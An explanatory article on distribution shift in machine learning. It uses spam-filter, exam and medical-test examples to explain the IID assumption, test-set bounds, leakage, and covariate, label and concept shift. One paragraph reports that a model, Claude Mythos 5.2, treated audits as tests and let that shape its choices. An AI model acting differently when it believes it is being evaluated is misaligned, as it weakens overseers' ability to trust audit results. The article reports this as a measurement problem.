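# Distribution shift: when the data a model meets differ from the data it learned from

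## What is assumed about training data and test data?

In machine learning, people fit a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The model then makes predictions about new cases, such as whether an email is spam or whether a scan shows a tumour. Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the examples and the process that produces the new cases. The usual assurances about a model's accuracy depend on the two processes being the same. Beery (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization*, a lecture given at MIT, describes this assumption as the standard setting of machine learning and then says that it does not hold in reality.

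### From a mailbox to a working filter

A small spam filter can show where the assumption comes in. In June and July 1999, according to Iowa Biostat, George Forman of Hewlett-Packard assembled a personal collection of emails to help tell spam from ordinary mail. The collection, available as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), holds 4,601 messages, of which 1,813 are spam according to the documentation at NYU. The spam came from the postmaster and from people who had filed it, and the legitimate messages came from filed work and personal email. Forman and three colleagues reduced each message to 57 numbers. Most of these give the percentage of the message's words that match a particular word, such as "remove" or "order", and a few measure the length of its runs of capital letters.

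Let x be the 57 numbers and y the correct answer, spam or not spam. The distribution, written p(x, y), gives the probability of each possible case. It determines both how common each kind of message is and how often that kind is spam. Nobody knows p, so the developer has to work with 4,601 cases drawn from it.

Suppose the developer shuffles the messages and splits them into three sets. The first 2,601 messages are training data, which the developer uses to fit the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Another 1,000 are validation data, used to choose between rival versions of the filter. The last 1,000 are test data, used only to estimate how well the finished filter will do. Deployment data are the messages that arrive once the filter is running in somebody's mailbox. They come without correct answers attached, so nobody can simply count the filter's mistakes at that stage.

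Dealing the messages at random makes the piles alike, even if the mail changed between the first message and the last. In the textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) recommends shuffling in general, since a file may be in alphabetical order, for example. For a series of product reviews in order of date, though, Seldin suggests that a developer may want to train on the earlier reviews and validate on the later ones to get some idea of how much things vary over time, which a shuffled split cannot show.

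### Loss, and three kinds of error

A loss is a number that measures how bad a mistake is. The simplest, zero-one loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the share of answers that are wrong. In practice, some mistakes are usually worse than others. In Seldin's example, a fire alarm guards a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a call to the fire brigade costs 2,000, which makes a missed fire 1,500 times as expensive as a false alarm. In spam filtering, a false alarm is worse than a miss, since most people would rather delete an advertisement than lose a letter. Filters built on Spambase typically got about 7% of messages wrong, but when they were required to block no legitimate messages in the data, they let 20 to 25% of the spam through.

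Call the filter h, so that h(x) is its verdict on a message, and write ℓ for the loss. On n test messages the test error is an average:

test error = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(h(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

The training error is the same sum over the training messages. What the owner of the mailbox cares about is a different quantity, the error on the whole population of messages that p could produce, or true error for short:

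true error = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where (x, y) follows p

The E stands for expectation, an average that weights every possible message by its probability. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the true error as the error one would find on an infinite stream of further examples from the same distribution. We can't compute it, because p is unknown and the stream never ends, so we estimate it from the test error, which is easy to compute.

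### What the IID assumption buys

The IID assumption (for "independent and identically distributed") is that every example, whether a training message, a test message or a message still to come, is drawn independently from the same distribution. Seldin includes this assumption in the definition of the learning problem. The learner receives a sample from an unknown but fixed distribution p, returns a prediction rule, and then has to predict y for new cases from p.

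Once this holds, and the filter is fixed before anyone opens the test pile, each test message amounts to one toss of a biased coin. The coin lands on "mistake" with a probability equal to the true error. Estimating the true error is then the old problem of estimating a coin's bias from n tosses, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. For any loss between 0 and 1, and any margin ε,

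P(|test error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). The margin is 4.3 percentage points for n = 1,000 and 1.4 points for n = 10,000. So if the filter misjudges 70 of its 1,000 test messages, a test error of 7%, the true error lies between 2.7% and 11.3% with 95% confidence. With the same test error on 10,000 messages, the range would be 5.6% to 8.4%. The 95% describes the procedure, in that at most one in twenty of the test sets the developer might have drawn would give a gap as wide as the margin.

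Halving the margin of error takes four times as much data. For a margin of one percentage point, Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* gives roughly 15,000 examples, using a one-sided form of the inequality, which covers misses in only one direction. Covering both directions takes about 18,400. The bound is conservative, and a rougher calculation with the bell curve gives 10,000 even in the worst case, a filter that is wrong half the time, and fewer when errors are rare.

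The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a filter with 57 parameters and a network with a billion get the same margin from the same test set. It does not include p either, so the margin holds for any distribution of mail, provided that the test messages and the future messages both come from that distribution.

The independence half of the assumption is easier to overlook. Spammers send the same text to thousands of people, and if copies of one message are in both the training and test sets, the test partly measures memorization. Google's machine-learning course uses a spam filter to illustrate this problem and advises deleting any validation or test example that duplicates a training example. Duplicates within the test set also make its results less reliable than its size suggests. If a thousand test messages are really fifty messages repeated twenty times each, the reliability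 of the measured accuracy is much closer to that of a test on fifty independent messages than on a thousand.

### Why the training data cannot do the same job

The developer can't skip the test and apply the inequality to the training error instead, even though the training messages also came from p and there are more of them. The inequality requires the filter to be fixed before the messages are drawn, but the developer chose this filter, out of all those the parameters allow, because it did well on the training messages.

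Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one will almost certainly hit the bull's-eye by luck and be sent to the competition. Similarly, a filter that labels each message by tossing a fair coin has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. With a hundred such filters, all tossing independently, the chance that at least one gets eight or more right is 99.6%, even though each filter's true error is one half.

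Hoeffding's inequality still gives a bound when a model is chosen from a list of candidates, as long as the list is fixed in advance, but the bound is weaker. *Lecture 25 Generalization* (Chan, 2020) shows that with M candidates, the bound on the probability of a misleading score grows from 2 × exp(−2nε²) to M times that. For a thousand candidates and 10,000 messages, the margin widens from 1.4 points to 2.3, which is still tolerable. But parameters usually vary continuously, so even a straight-line fit has infinitely many candidates, and the bound becomes uninformative. Learning theorists have found ways to replace M with a measure of how rich the candidate set is. For deep neural networks, the resulting guarantees require impractical amounts of data, perhaps trillions of examples according to *Dive into Deep Learning*, while the networks often do well with thousands. Practitioners therefore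 rely on data held back from training.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the filter copies the answer of the training message most similar to the new one, a method called "nearest neighbour". Every training message is most similar to itself, so unless identical messages have different answers, the training error is zero, whatever the true error may be.

The third pile is needed for the same reason. A developer who lets the K most similar messages vote, instead of just one, has to choose K, and takes the value with the lowest validation error. As with the archers, the winner's validation error tends to be too low, and only fresh data can give an unbiased figure. Test data are no longer fresh once the developer uses them to make a choice, for example by trying a neural network after a disappointing result and keeping it because it beat the old filter on the test messages. Seldin therefore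 recommends keeping some data "in a locker until the final evaluation moment".

Researchers are much less strict in practice. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt points out that they put their test sets on the internet for everyone to reuse. In theory, this should have ruined the test sets. Hardt reads the evidence as showing that the ranking of models mostly carried over to other data sets, but their accuracy figures did not. Large language models pose a harder problem. Companies train them on much of the public web, and an evaluator can neither know nor control whether the test questions were included, so evaluators can only guess whether the training and test data are separate, as the coin-tossing argument requires.

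### Overfitting and distribution shift

Overfitting is easily confused with distribution shift, but it can happen even when every example comes from the same distribution p. A model overfits when it fits the training data more closely than the distribution behind them, so that its training error is well below its true error. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) proposes a formal test based on the gap between the average errors on the training data and the test data. If both averages should be close to the true error, they should also be close to each other, so a wide gap indicates overfitting.

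Distribution shift is the failure of the "identically distributed" half of the IID assumption. The training and test messages follow p, the deployment messages follow some other distribution q, and q differs from p, whether in the kinds of message that arrive, the share of spam among them or what counts as spam. Hoeffding's inequality remains perfectly true in that case, but the true error that it pins down is the error under p, and the filter is now at work under q. If deployment error means the expected loss under q, the whole disappointment splits into two parts:

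deployment error − training error = (true error − training error) + (deployment error − true error)

The first bracket is overfitting and the second is the effect of the shift. A test set drawn from p can reveal overfitting but contains no information about the effect of the shift.

The legitimate mail in Forman's collection was largely personal, so the word "george" and the area code 650 are signs of a legitimate message there, according to the notes to the data set. A filter that relies on them will pass its test, because the test messages come from the same mail, but it will be less useful after a shift to the mail of someone with a different name in another town.

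Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *A review of spam email detection*, measured how much accuracy a spam filter can lose in such a move. They trained a support vector machine, a standard method that draws a boundary between two classes, on the word frequencies of 6,047 emails from a public collection, SpamAssassin. They first tested it on the same collection using cross-validation, which means they split the emails into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Accuracy was 99.33%. On the Enron-Spam collection, whose legitimate mail came from six employees of the energy company Enron, a filter trained on SpamAssassin scored 63.48% and marked 59% of the legitimate messages as spam.

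Overfitting can explain hardly any of that. Training error cannot fall below zero and the error on held-out SpamAssassin mail was 0.67%, so the first bracket is at most about 0.7 points, or perhaps slightly more because the researchers chose their settings after trying several. The second bracket accounts for the remaining 36 points or so. The Enron messages were not especially hard to sort, since the same kind of filter, trained on Enron mail, got 97.97% of them right. The filters are simple and the mail is old, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much accuracy a current email service would lose.

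## What does the comparison with homework and exams explain, and where does it mislead?

Teachers of machine learning often explain training and test data by comparing them with homework and an exam. Abu-Mostafa, Magdon-Ismail and Lin (2012), in *Learning from Data*, open their chapter on generalization with a professor who hands out practice problems and solutions before the final. The practice problems correspond to the training set. They aren't the problems on the exam, but students who work through them do better on it. The professor could raise the marks much further by handing out the exam itself, but the marks would then no longer measure how well the students have learned the course, which is their only purpose.

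Dive into Deep Learning describes two students who both prepare with past exam papers. Extraordinary Ellie memorizes all the answers. Inductive Irene has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, which give her the right answer 90% of the time. If the final consists of recycled questions, Ellie scores 100%. If every question is new, Ellie may freeze, while Irene might well still score 90%. Ellie is an extreme case of overfitting, much like the spam filter that copies the answer of the most similar training message.

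The two books use the exam differently. For Abu-Mostafa and colleagues, it measures learning, which is what matters. In the story of Ellie and Irene, the goal is to do well on the final exam, and the past papers are preparation for it. A machine-learning project has both kinds of exam: a test set that measures the model, and a deployment in which its answers have consequences. Calling both "the exam" does no harm as long as they follow the same distribution, but when they don't, using one word for both makes the difference hard to describe.

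The comparison is still in everyday use. Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, a guest article for VentureBeat, complains that developers test most models the way students cram, on clean and familiar material, and that the models then get worse in use without anyone noticing. Familiarity and cleanness are separate faults. Familiar test material repeats questions the model has already met, while material that is cleaner than what arrives in use may contain new questions that are still unlike the ones the model will face.

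### Fresh questions, leaked questions and a new syllabus

Suppose first that the examiner writes new questions on the same syllabus and in the same style as before. The IID assumption describes this situation, so Irene's 90% on past papers she hadn't studied is a fair forecast of her result. Doing well on such questions is generalization in the ordinary sense.

Exam questions can leak, and so can test data. Researchers call it contamination, or leakage, when test cases or information about them get into the training. Suppose the exam is multiple choice with four options, and Ellie guesses whenever she doesn't recognize a question. If half the questions are recycled, she averages 62.5%, compared with 25% on entirely new questions. If more than about 87% are recycled, she overtakes Irene, so a severe leak can put the wrong candidate first as well as inflate scores.

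Information from a test can leak into training even if no whole question does. Abu-Mostafa and colleagues describe an investment bank that tries to predict, from the previous 20 days, whether the dollar will rise or fall against the pound. The bank has eight years of daily rates, trains on 75% of the data and tests on the rest. Over the 500 test days the system gets the direction right 52.1% of the time, for a cumulative profit of 22%, but in live trading it loses money. Before splitting the data, the bank had rescaled the whole series of daily changes to have an average of zero and a variance of one, so the test days slightly influenced the numbers the system trained on. Rescaling without the test days gives lower profits on those same days, which suggests that the leak was to blame and not just a change in the market. The test result was also weak evidence, since tossing a coin would do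 as well over 500 days in nearly a fifth of trials. Pandey mentions another kind of leak, in which training data date from after the test period, as if a student had studied the 2026 textbook before sitting the 2025 exam.

If exam questions leak, the same examiner can fix the problem by writing new ones. New questions don't help when the syllabus or marking scheme changes, which is the school equivalent of distribution shift. For example, Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back in 2022. A pupil who learned the answer from the 2021 papers loses the mark in 2023 because the marking scheme now has a different correct answer. That pupil has seen no leaked questions and may have known the geography of 2021 very well. When the syllabus changes, the old answers may all still be correct, but the exam covers topics that the old papers rarely included.

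Irene is as exposed to these changes as Ellie. Her 90% measures how well her patterns fit the old examiner's questions. *Dive into Deep Learning* states that if the distribution may shift between training and testing, we can't conclude anything about generalization without assuming something further about how the two distributions are related.

In this comparison, deployment is the job that people take the exam to qualify for. It need not involve any shift, since the job may consist of the same sort of tasks as the exam. But a job has no examiner, so if the work comes to differ from what the syllabus covered, there is no falling score to show it. How closely exam marks track useful work is an empirical question, which researchers have long studied for people and others now study for AI benchmarks.

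### An exam from the homework's own question bank

In school, different people often set the homework and the final exam. A developer who shuffles a data set and holds part of it back for testing draws both from the same source, like a tutor who picks a thousand questions at random from a box, teaches from the rest, and then sets those thousand as the final. The student hasn't seen the exam questions, so the exam will expose one who, like Ellie, only memorized answers. But any peculiarity of the box will be in both sets of questions, as the word "george" was in Forman's mail, so the exam won't show whether the student relies on it.

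Suppose the longest of the four options is correct for 90% of the questions in the box. Irene can then score 90% by always picking the longest option, the same score as a classmate who knows the subject. If another examiner writes questions in which length is unrelated to correctness, her score drops to 25%.

A longer final exam, meaning a larger test set, wouldn't show whether deployment data will follow the same distribution as the training data. The developer draws the test set from the same pool as the training data, whether or not the deployment data will match that pool. Each possible test score is therefore exactly as likely if the deployment data will match as if they won't, so the score is no evidence either way. *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification* (2021) makes a parallel point about training data. Infinitely many training examples would determine the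 training distribution exactly but leave the test distribution uncertain. Where that uncertainty is the main source of error, additional training examples help less and less.

In their textbook, Abu-Mostafa and colleagues describe a bank that learns to approve credit cards from the records of its past customers. The records leave out everyone the bank turned down, since nobody knows how those people would have repaid. A test set held back from the same records leaves them out as well. Future applicants will include people like them, but the test score doesn't measure how well the model will judge those applicants. If the bank has no data on rejected applicants, the textbook's advice is to acknowledge the bias, because not much else can be done.

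Developers of large language models decide how much of each kind of text to train on, and they also have some choice of exam. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) divides their evaluations into those that use roughly the training mix, those that cover only some of the training domains, and those that lie outside the training domains or differ from them substantially in source, format, language or style. Results on the training mix show most directly how well a method achieves its training objective. The outside evaluations come closer to testing transfer, much as a paper from another examination board would. But a model that does well on one outside evaluation may still do badly in deployment, where the data may differ again, just as a pupil who copes with one other board's paper may not cope with a third board's.

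### Should the homework mirror the exam?

The comparison suggests making the homework as much like the exam as possible. Abu-Mostafa and colleagues likewise tell readers to make sure that the training and testing distributions are the same, which is a sensible precaution against accidental mismatches. But someone who can choose the training data may do better with homework that differs from the exam, even if they know exactly what the exam contains.

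Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, show this with a history exam. Next week's paper will be 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. The pupil finds the topics equally familiar and equally hard, has unlimited practice material for both, and has 100 hours to study. The error rate on each topic is one divided by the hours spent on it, the same kind of curve as in linear regression, where the error shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. If the pupil gives a fraction q of the time to European history, the expected error on the whole exam is

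L(q) = 0.9/(100q) + 0.1/(100(1 − q))

If the pupil divides 100 hours of study in the same proportions as the exam, 90 hours go to the European questions and 10 to the Chinese ones. The pupil then gets 1/90, or 1.1%, of the European questions wrong and 1/10, or 10%, of the Chinese ones. Weighted by its share of the exam, each topic adds one percentage point to the overall error, for a total of 2.0%. If the pupil instead spends 75 hours on the European questions and 25 on the Chinese ones, the European error rises to 1.3% and the Chinese error falls to 4%. The two topics now add 1.2 points and 0.4 points, so the total is 1.6%, a fifth lower.

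To find the best split, consider what one more hour is worth. For a topic with exam share p on which the pupil has already spent n hours, another hour lowers the exam error by about p/n². At 90 and 10 hours, that is 0.011 percentage points for European history and 0.1 points for Chinese history, nine times as much, so the pupil should move time across. Moving time stops paying when an hour is worth the same on both sides:

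0.9/n₁² = 0.1/n₂², so n₁/n₂ = √0.9/√0.1 = 3

This gives 75 hours and 25 hours. The best study times are proportional to the square roots of the exam shares. This is because the early hours on a topic are the most productive, and a pupil who divides study time in the same proportions as the exam spends too few of those hours on the smaller topic.

The pupil doesn't need to find the best split exactly. An even split of 50 hours each also gives exactly 2.0%, so any European share between 50% and 90% beats copying the exam's proportions. The pupil could also use the gain to study less, since 80 well-divided hours give the same 2.0% as 100 hours in the exam's proportions.

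The gain depends on the learning curve. If the error on a topic falls as 1/n^α, the best share of time is proportional to p^(1/(1+α)). With a slower curve, where α = ½ and halving the error takes four times the study, the best split is about 81 to 19. Compared with matching the exam's proportions, this lowers the total error only from 12.65% to 12.29%, which less than six extra hours of study would also achieve. An even split now gives an error of 14.1%, worse than matching the exam. The gain grows again when there are many small topics. For a test where one topic makes up 70% and 99 others share the rest, with α = 0.28, Medvedev and colleagues calculate that the best mix reaches any given error with about 25% less data.

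They also consider plain memorization, where a learner who has seen a fact once knows it. Suppose 90% of exam questions ask for one fact and 10% ask for another, and the pupil prepares by drawing ten flash cards at random. If the facts come up on the cards in the exam's proportions, the pupil has a 35% chance of never seeing the rare one, and the expected error is 3.5%. If both facts are equally likely to come up, the expected error is 0.1%.

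These results rest on assumptions that a real developer would have to check. In the history exam, studying one topic teaches nothing about the other, although Medvedev and colleagues find the same effect of the proportions for the most commonly studied learning curves in which topics do help each other. The pupil also knows the exam's mix, but Medvedev and colleagues argue that a rough estimate would do, such as one from a crude classifier that sorts a sample of test questions by topic. In this example, the 75/25 split is also safer if the exam has much more Chinese history than estimated. If half the exam is Chinese history, the pupil who split the time 75/25 gets 2.7% wrong, and the pupil who split it 90/10 gets 5.6% wrong.

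An accidental shift can still do harm. The pupil chose the mismatch with the exam in mind and still studied both topics. A pupil whose textbook happened to leave out Chinese history would have to guess the answers to a tenth of the exam.

### Examples that teach more than others

Mismatched training can also help when there are no separate topics, as González and Abu-Mostafa reported in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (2015). Abu-Mostafa is also the first author of the textbook that recommends matching, published three years earlier. González's doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology (2015) describes the experiment, which used 31 distributions of inputs over the same interval. For each pair of distributions, González trained a classifier on 100 points from one, tested it on 10,000 points from the other, and repeated this with a thousand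 different rules to learn.

With the test distribution fixed, mismatched training gave the lower error in most runs for 14% of the pairs. When the learner predicted a number instead of a class, the figure was 21% with 500 training points and 20% with 3,000, so the effect isn't confined to small samples. Matching was still the better choice for most pairs, and where it was worse, the difference could be tiny. In one worked case, the average error was 1.0429 with mismatched data and 1.0440 with matched data, where 1 is the unavoidable error from noise.

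A much smaller example in the thesis shows more clearly where an advantage can come from. The learner has to find a curve made of one cosine wave and one sine wave by estimating the heights of the two waves from three noisy measurements. The test points fall equally often at −3/4, 0 and 1/4. The best training distribution puts no weight on 1/4 and 42% of its weight on −1/4 and 3/4, which never occur in the test. This is because the curve's value at 1/4 is always the negative of its value at −3/4, so a learner who measures at both points measures the same thing twice. A third of all training sets drawn in the test's proportions leave the two heights undetermined, compared with 18% of those drawn from the best distribution. González assigns each of these failures the largest finite error that any training set gives. Counted this way, the average error falls from 1.58 to 1.14 times the variance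 of the noise.

González fixes the learning method in advance, and Medvedev and colleagues take the learning curves as given. A better method might get just as much out of matched data, in which case the apparent benefit of a mismatch would only reflect a poor learning method. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) addresses this objection by allowing the best efficient learner for each training distribution, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The answer depends on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they exist, as much of cryptography assumes, an efficient learner can master some tasks from mismatched data but not from matched data.

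The proof uses a rule with a secret key of n bits. Anyone with the key can quickly answer any question, but without it the answers to ordinary questions are as hard to predict as coin tosses. Exam questions are drawn at random from all 2ⁿ possible questions. But there are n special questions whose answers are each one bit of the key. With n = 100, the chance that a random question is special is less than 1 in 10²⁸, so a learner who practises on exam-like questions will almost certainly never see one. If the learner practises on the 100 special questions instead, it gets the whole key and can then answer every other question.

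Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example relies on some questions being far more informative than others, and leaves open whether more natural examples exist. The theorem also applies only to efficient learners, because a learner with unlimited computing time could learn from a manageable number of matched examples. The theorem refutes the claim that matching is always best, but it gives a developer no reason to expect a gain from mismatch on a particular data set.

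### What pupils know about the exam

Medvedev's pupil can plan a timetable because schools publish the syllabus, announce changes to it and explain how examiners will mark. A pupil can also usually tell when a question covers something nobody taught, and can ask about it or leave it blank. An ordinary classifier, however, gets its parameters from the examples alone and returns one of a fixed set of answers to any input. If a filter trained on Forman's 1999 mail receives an invoice in Portuguese, it will still measure how often "remove" and "order" appear and return "spam" or "not spam".

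Developers can reduce this difference by letting a model pass doubtful cases to a person, or by letting a chatbot ask its user what a question means. But passing on doubtful cases requires a confidence score that is low when the model is likely to be wrong, and Pandey warns that such scores are usually inaccurate, especially after a shift. Pupils also have years of experience from outside the homework, so a new topic is rarely completely unfamiliar to them. Large language models learn from a vast range of text, which gives them something similar.

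Pupils know when they are sitting an exam, and some recent models show signs of the same awareness. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated its situation as a test, and let this shape a choice, in a larger share of audit transcripts than three earlier models did. Good behaviour in such an audit may not carry over to ordinary use, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes what the model does.

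## In what ways can the two sets of data differ?

In school, a new syllabus changes which questions come up, and a new marking scheme changes which answers are right. The distribution p(x, y) covers both, but we can factor it to keep them apart:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y given x)

For a spam filter, p(x) gives how often messages with a particular set of word counts arrive, and p(y given x) gives the share of those messages that are spam. The same distribution also factors the other way round:

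p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x given y)

Now p(y) is the share of spam in the mail as a whole, and p(x given y) describes what spam looks like and what legitimate mail looks like. Researchers classify shifts by the factor that changes:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes while p(y given x) stays fixed. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.
- Label shift: p(y) changes while p(x given y) stays fixed. The "label" is the correct answer.
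- Concept shift: p(y given x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer or different odds of one.

Some definitions of concept shift are narrower. The definition in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict how students will answer questions, also requires p(x) to stay the same.

### Rare cases become common

Suppose a model gets 2% of common cases wrong and 40% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 5% of the test data, the test error is

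0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%

If they make up half of the deployment data, the error is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%

The model and the right answer to every case are the same. Only the mix of cases has changed, which makes this a covariate shift. Researchers also call it a subgroup shift, because each group's share of the data changes while the group itself stays the same. A covariate shift can also lower the error, which would fall to 2% here if the rare cases disappeared.

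The two sets of data often differ because of biased sampling. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers of safety-critical systems often have too few examples of some situations because collecting them would be expensive or dangerous. The data can also differ because a system is moved to another place. For example, a car designed for American roads would meet different vehicles, weather and road layouts in Britain.

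Hodge and colleagues also list faulty instruments, such as a camera that starts producing blurred images. One of their examples, a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit, fits the definition less well. Suppose x is the recorded number and y is whether the road is icy. A reading of 30 means a hot day in Celsius and a frost in Fahrenheit. A switch of units therefore changes the probability of ice at x = 30, which makes it a concept shift, even though roads still ice over under the same conditions.

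### A disease becomes less common

A medical test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity comes out positive for 90% of people who have the disease and negative for 80% of those who don't. If 1,000 people take the test and half of them are ill, 450 of the ill and 100 of the healthy test positive. The chance that a positive result is right is 450/550, or 82%.

If the prevalence now falls to 5%, 45 of the 50 ill people test positive, and so do 190 of the 950 healthy ones. The chance that a positive result is right is now 45/235, or 19%. The test works as before on both ill and healthy people, so p(x given y) is unchanged and this is a label shift.

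A positive result always multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Even odds become 4.5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 4.5 to 19. Overall accuracy falls only slightly, from 85% to 80.5%, and the share of negative results that are correct rises from 89% to 99%.

Developers can cause a label shift without any change in the world. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of an image classifier trained on 1,000 pictures from each of 1,000 categories, even though some categories are far more common than others in the photographs people take.

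The prevalence example also shows that the three kinds of shift overlap. When p(y) changes and p(x given y) doesn't, p(y given x) usually changes too. Here, it falls from 82% to 19% for a positive result. Under the broad definition, this is also a concept shift, even though what counts as the disease hasn't changed.

### The right answer changes

In other cases, people do redefine the answer. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter mentions diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles and what counts as fashionable. It also maps the names Americans use for soft drinks, which vary by region. A translation system that learned the usual word in one region will choose the wrong word in another, although the drink is the same.

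Official rules can differ between places too. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of food stamps, for which American states have different eligibility rules. Two households with the same recorded income and size may therefore differ in eligibility if they live in different states.

Concept shift can be impossible to detect without new labels, because the distribution of inputs, p(x), may stay the same. If everyone swapped the words "cat" and "dog" tomorrow, a classifier would receive the same kinds of pictures as before, but every answer that used to be right would be wrong.

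### Which way the causes run

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) proposed judging which factor is likely to stay fixed by looking at whether x causes y or y causes x. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how common each cause is. If one of the two changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change with it.

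When x causes y, p(y given x) describes the mechanism that produces y, and a change in the distribution of x is a covariate shift. One example is predicting splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages, from a genome sequence. Genomes differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may be much the same, so a model that has learned how it works in one species might also work on another.

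When y causes x, the mechanism is p(x given y). For example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces an image, and a classifier has to infer the 7 from that image. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction. Diagnosis from symptoms is also anticausal, because diseases cause symptoms. In such problems, a change in how common the causes are is a label shift. In the prevalence example, the 90% and the 80% are part of the mechanism and can stay the same in another population, while the 82% depends on both the mechanism and the prevalence. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which looks back on this work, machine-learning classifiers often turned out to be solving anticausal problems.

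According to the theory, if x causes y, then p(x) contains no information about p(y given x), so extra inputs without labels shouldn't improve a model's estimate of p(y given x), but they might help if y causes x. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this prediction in the results of three earlier studies, though they ran no new experiments.

Their argument covers only the simplest case, in which no hidden factor influences both x and y. Real inputs also often include both causes and effects of y. A doctor diagnosing lung disease, for example, may know that the patient smokes, a possible cause, and coughs, an effect. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) deals with such mixtures and warns that anyone who assumes covariate shift is also making causal assumptions, usually without stating them.

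A model can fail under covariate shift even though the rule connecting x and y stays the same. Suppose that y is always exactly x², and that someone fits a straight line to data with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is never more than 0.17 off in that range, but at x = 3 it gives 2.8, while the right answer is 9. The line was a good approximation to the rule only where the training data lay.

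### Cases that the training data leave out

The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but those from healthy older men were much harder to get, so it asked students on a university campus to donate blood instead. It then asked for help with a classifier.

They explained that it would be easy to tell the two groups apart with nearly perfect accuracy, because students differ from elderly patients in age, hormone levels, diet, physical activity and alcohol consumption. These differences would not help a doctor decide which of two older men was ill. They thought the usual methods were unlikely to correct the problem. The company lost a lot of money.

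The chapter classes this as extreme covariate shift, but more than p(x) differs. In the start-up's data, blood samples with an older man's hormone levels always came from patients. In a clinic, many such samples would come from healthy men, so p(y given x) changes too, unless the other blood values are enough to determine the diagnosis. It isn't label shift either, because the healthy people in the training data are very different from the healthy people in the clinic.

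The combination "older and healthy" never occurred in the training data. The support of a distribution is the set of cases with non-zero probability under it, and here the clinic's support includes cases outside the training support. The same chapter describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the picture, because the training set contained no such pictures.

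Missing support is a more serious problem than rarity. Developers can correct for a rare kind of case by weighting each training example by how much more common its kind is in deployment than in training. If the training probability is zero, the weight is infinite and there is no example to apply it to. The definition of covariate shift is also hard to apply, because it requires p(y given x) to be the same in both distributions, and the training distribution doesn't define p(y given x) for an input that never occurs in it.

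For this reason, many theoretical results assume that every case with zero probability in training also has zero probability in deployment. Tasche (2026) makes this assumption in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* and calls it "rather strong".

Support can also be missing among the answers, when the new data contain a category that was absent from the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. If 5% of the signs a car encounters belong to categories its classifier lacks, the classifier can label at most 95% of them correctly.

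Researchers disagree about which type of shift includes new categories. Hodge and colleagues treat them as label shift, while *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, includes them under covariate shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls them "semantic shift". The standard definition of label shift doesn't quite fit, because it requires p(x given y) to stay the same, and p(x given y) is undefined in the training data for a category they don't include.

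### Several shifts at once

Nothing prevents p(x) and p(y) from changing for separate reasons. Tasche studies one family of such mixtures, called factorizable joint shift. The deployment distribution q comes from the training distribution p by multiplying the probability of each case by one factor that depends only on x and another that depends only on y:

q(x, y) = a(x) × b(y) × p(x, y)

The shift is a covariate shift if b(y) is 1 everywhere and a label shift if a(x) is 1 everywhere. Tasche proves that every shift in the family amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

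In the medical test example, suppose the prevalence first falls from 50% to 5%, which is a label shift. Out of 10,000 people, 450 are ill and test positive, 50 are ill and test negative, 1,900 are healthy and test positive, and 7,600 are healthy and test negative. If a clinic then sees everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, that is a covariate shift, and the four groups become 450, 5, 1,900 and 760.

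Among the clinic's patients, the test appears to have a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 29%, and it is right for only 39% of them. Compared with the original population, p(x), p(y), p(y given x) and p(x given y) have all changed, but the ratio of the odds of a positive result for the ill to those for the healthy has not. Originally, the odds were 9 to 1 for the ill and 1 to 4 for the healthy, a ratio of 36. At the clinic they are 90 to 1 and 2.5 to 1, which is the same ratio. A new version of the test that was better at telling the two groups apart would change this ratio, and the shift would fall outside Tasche's family.

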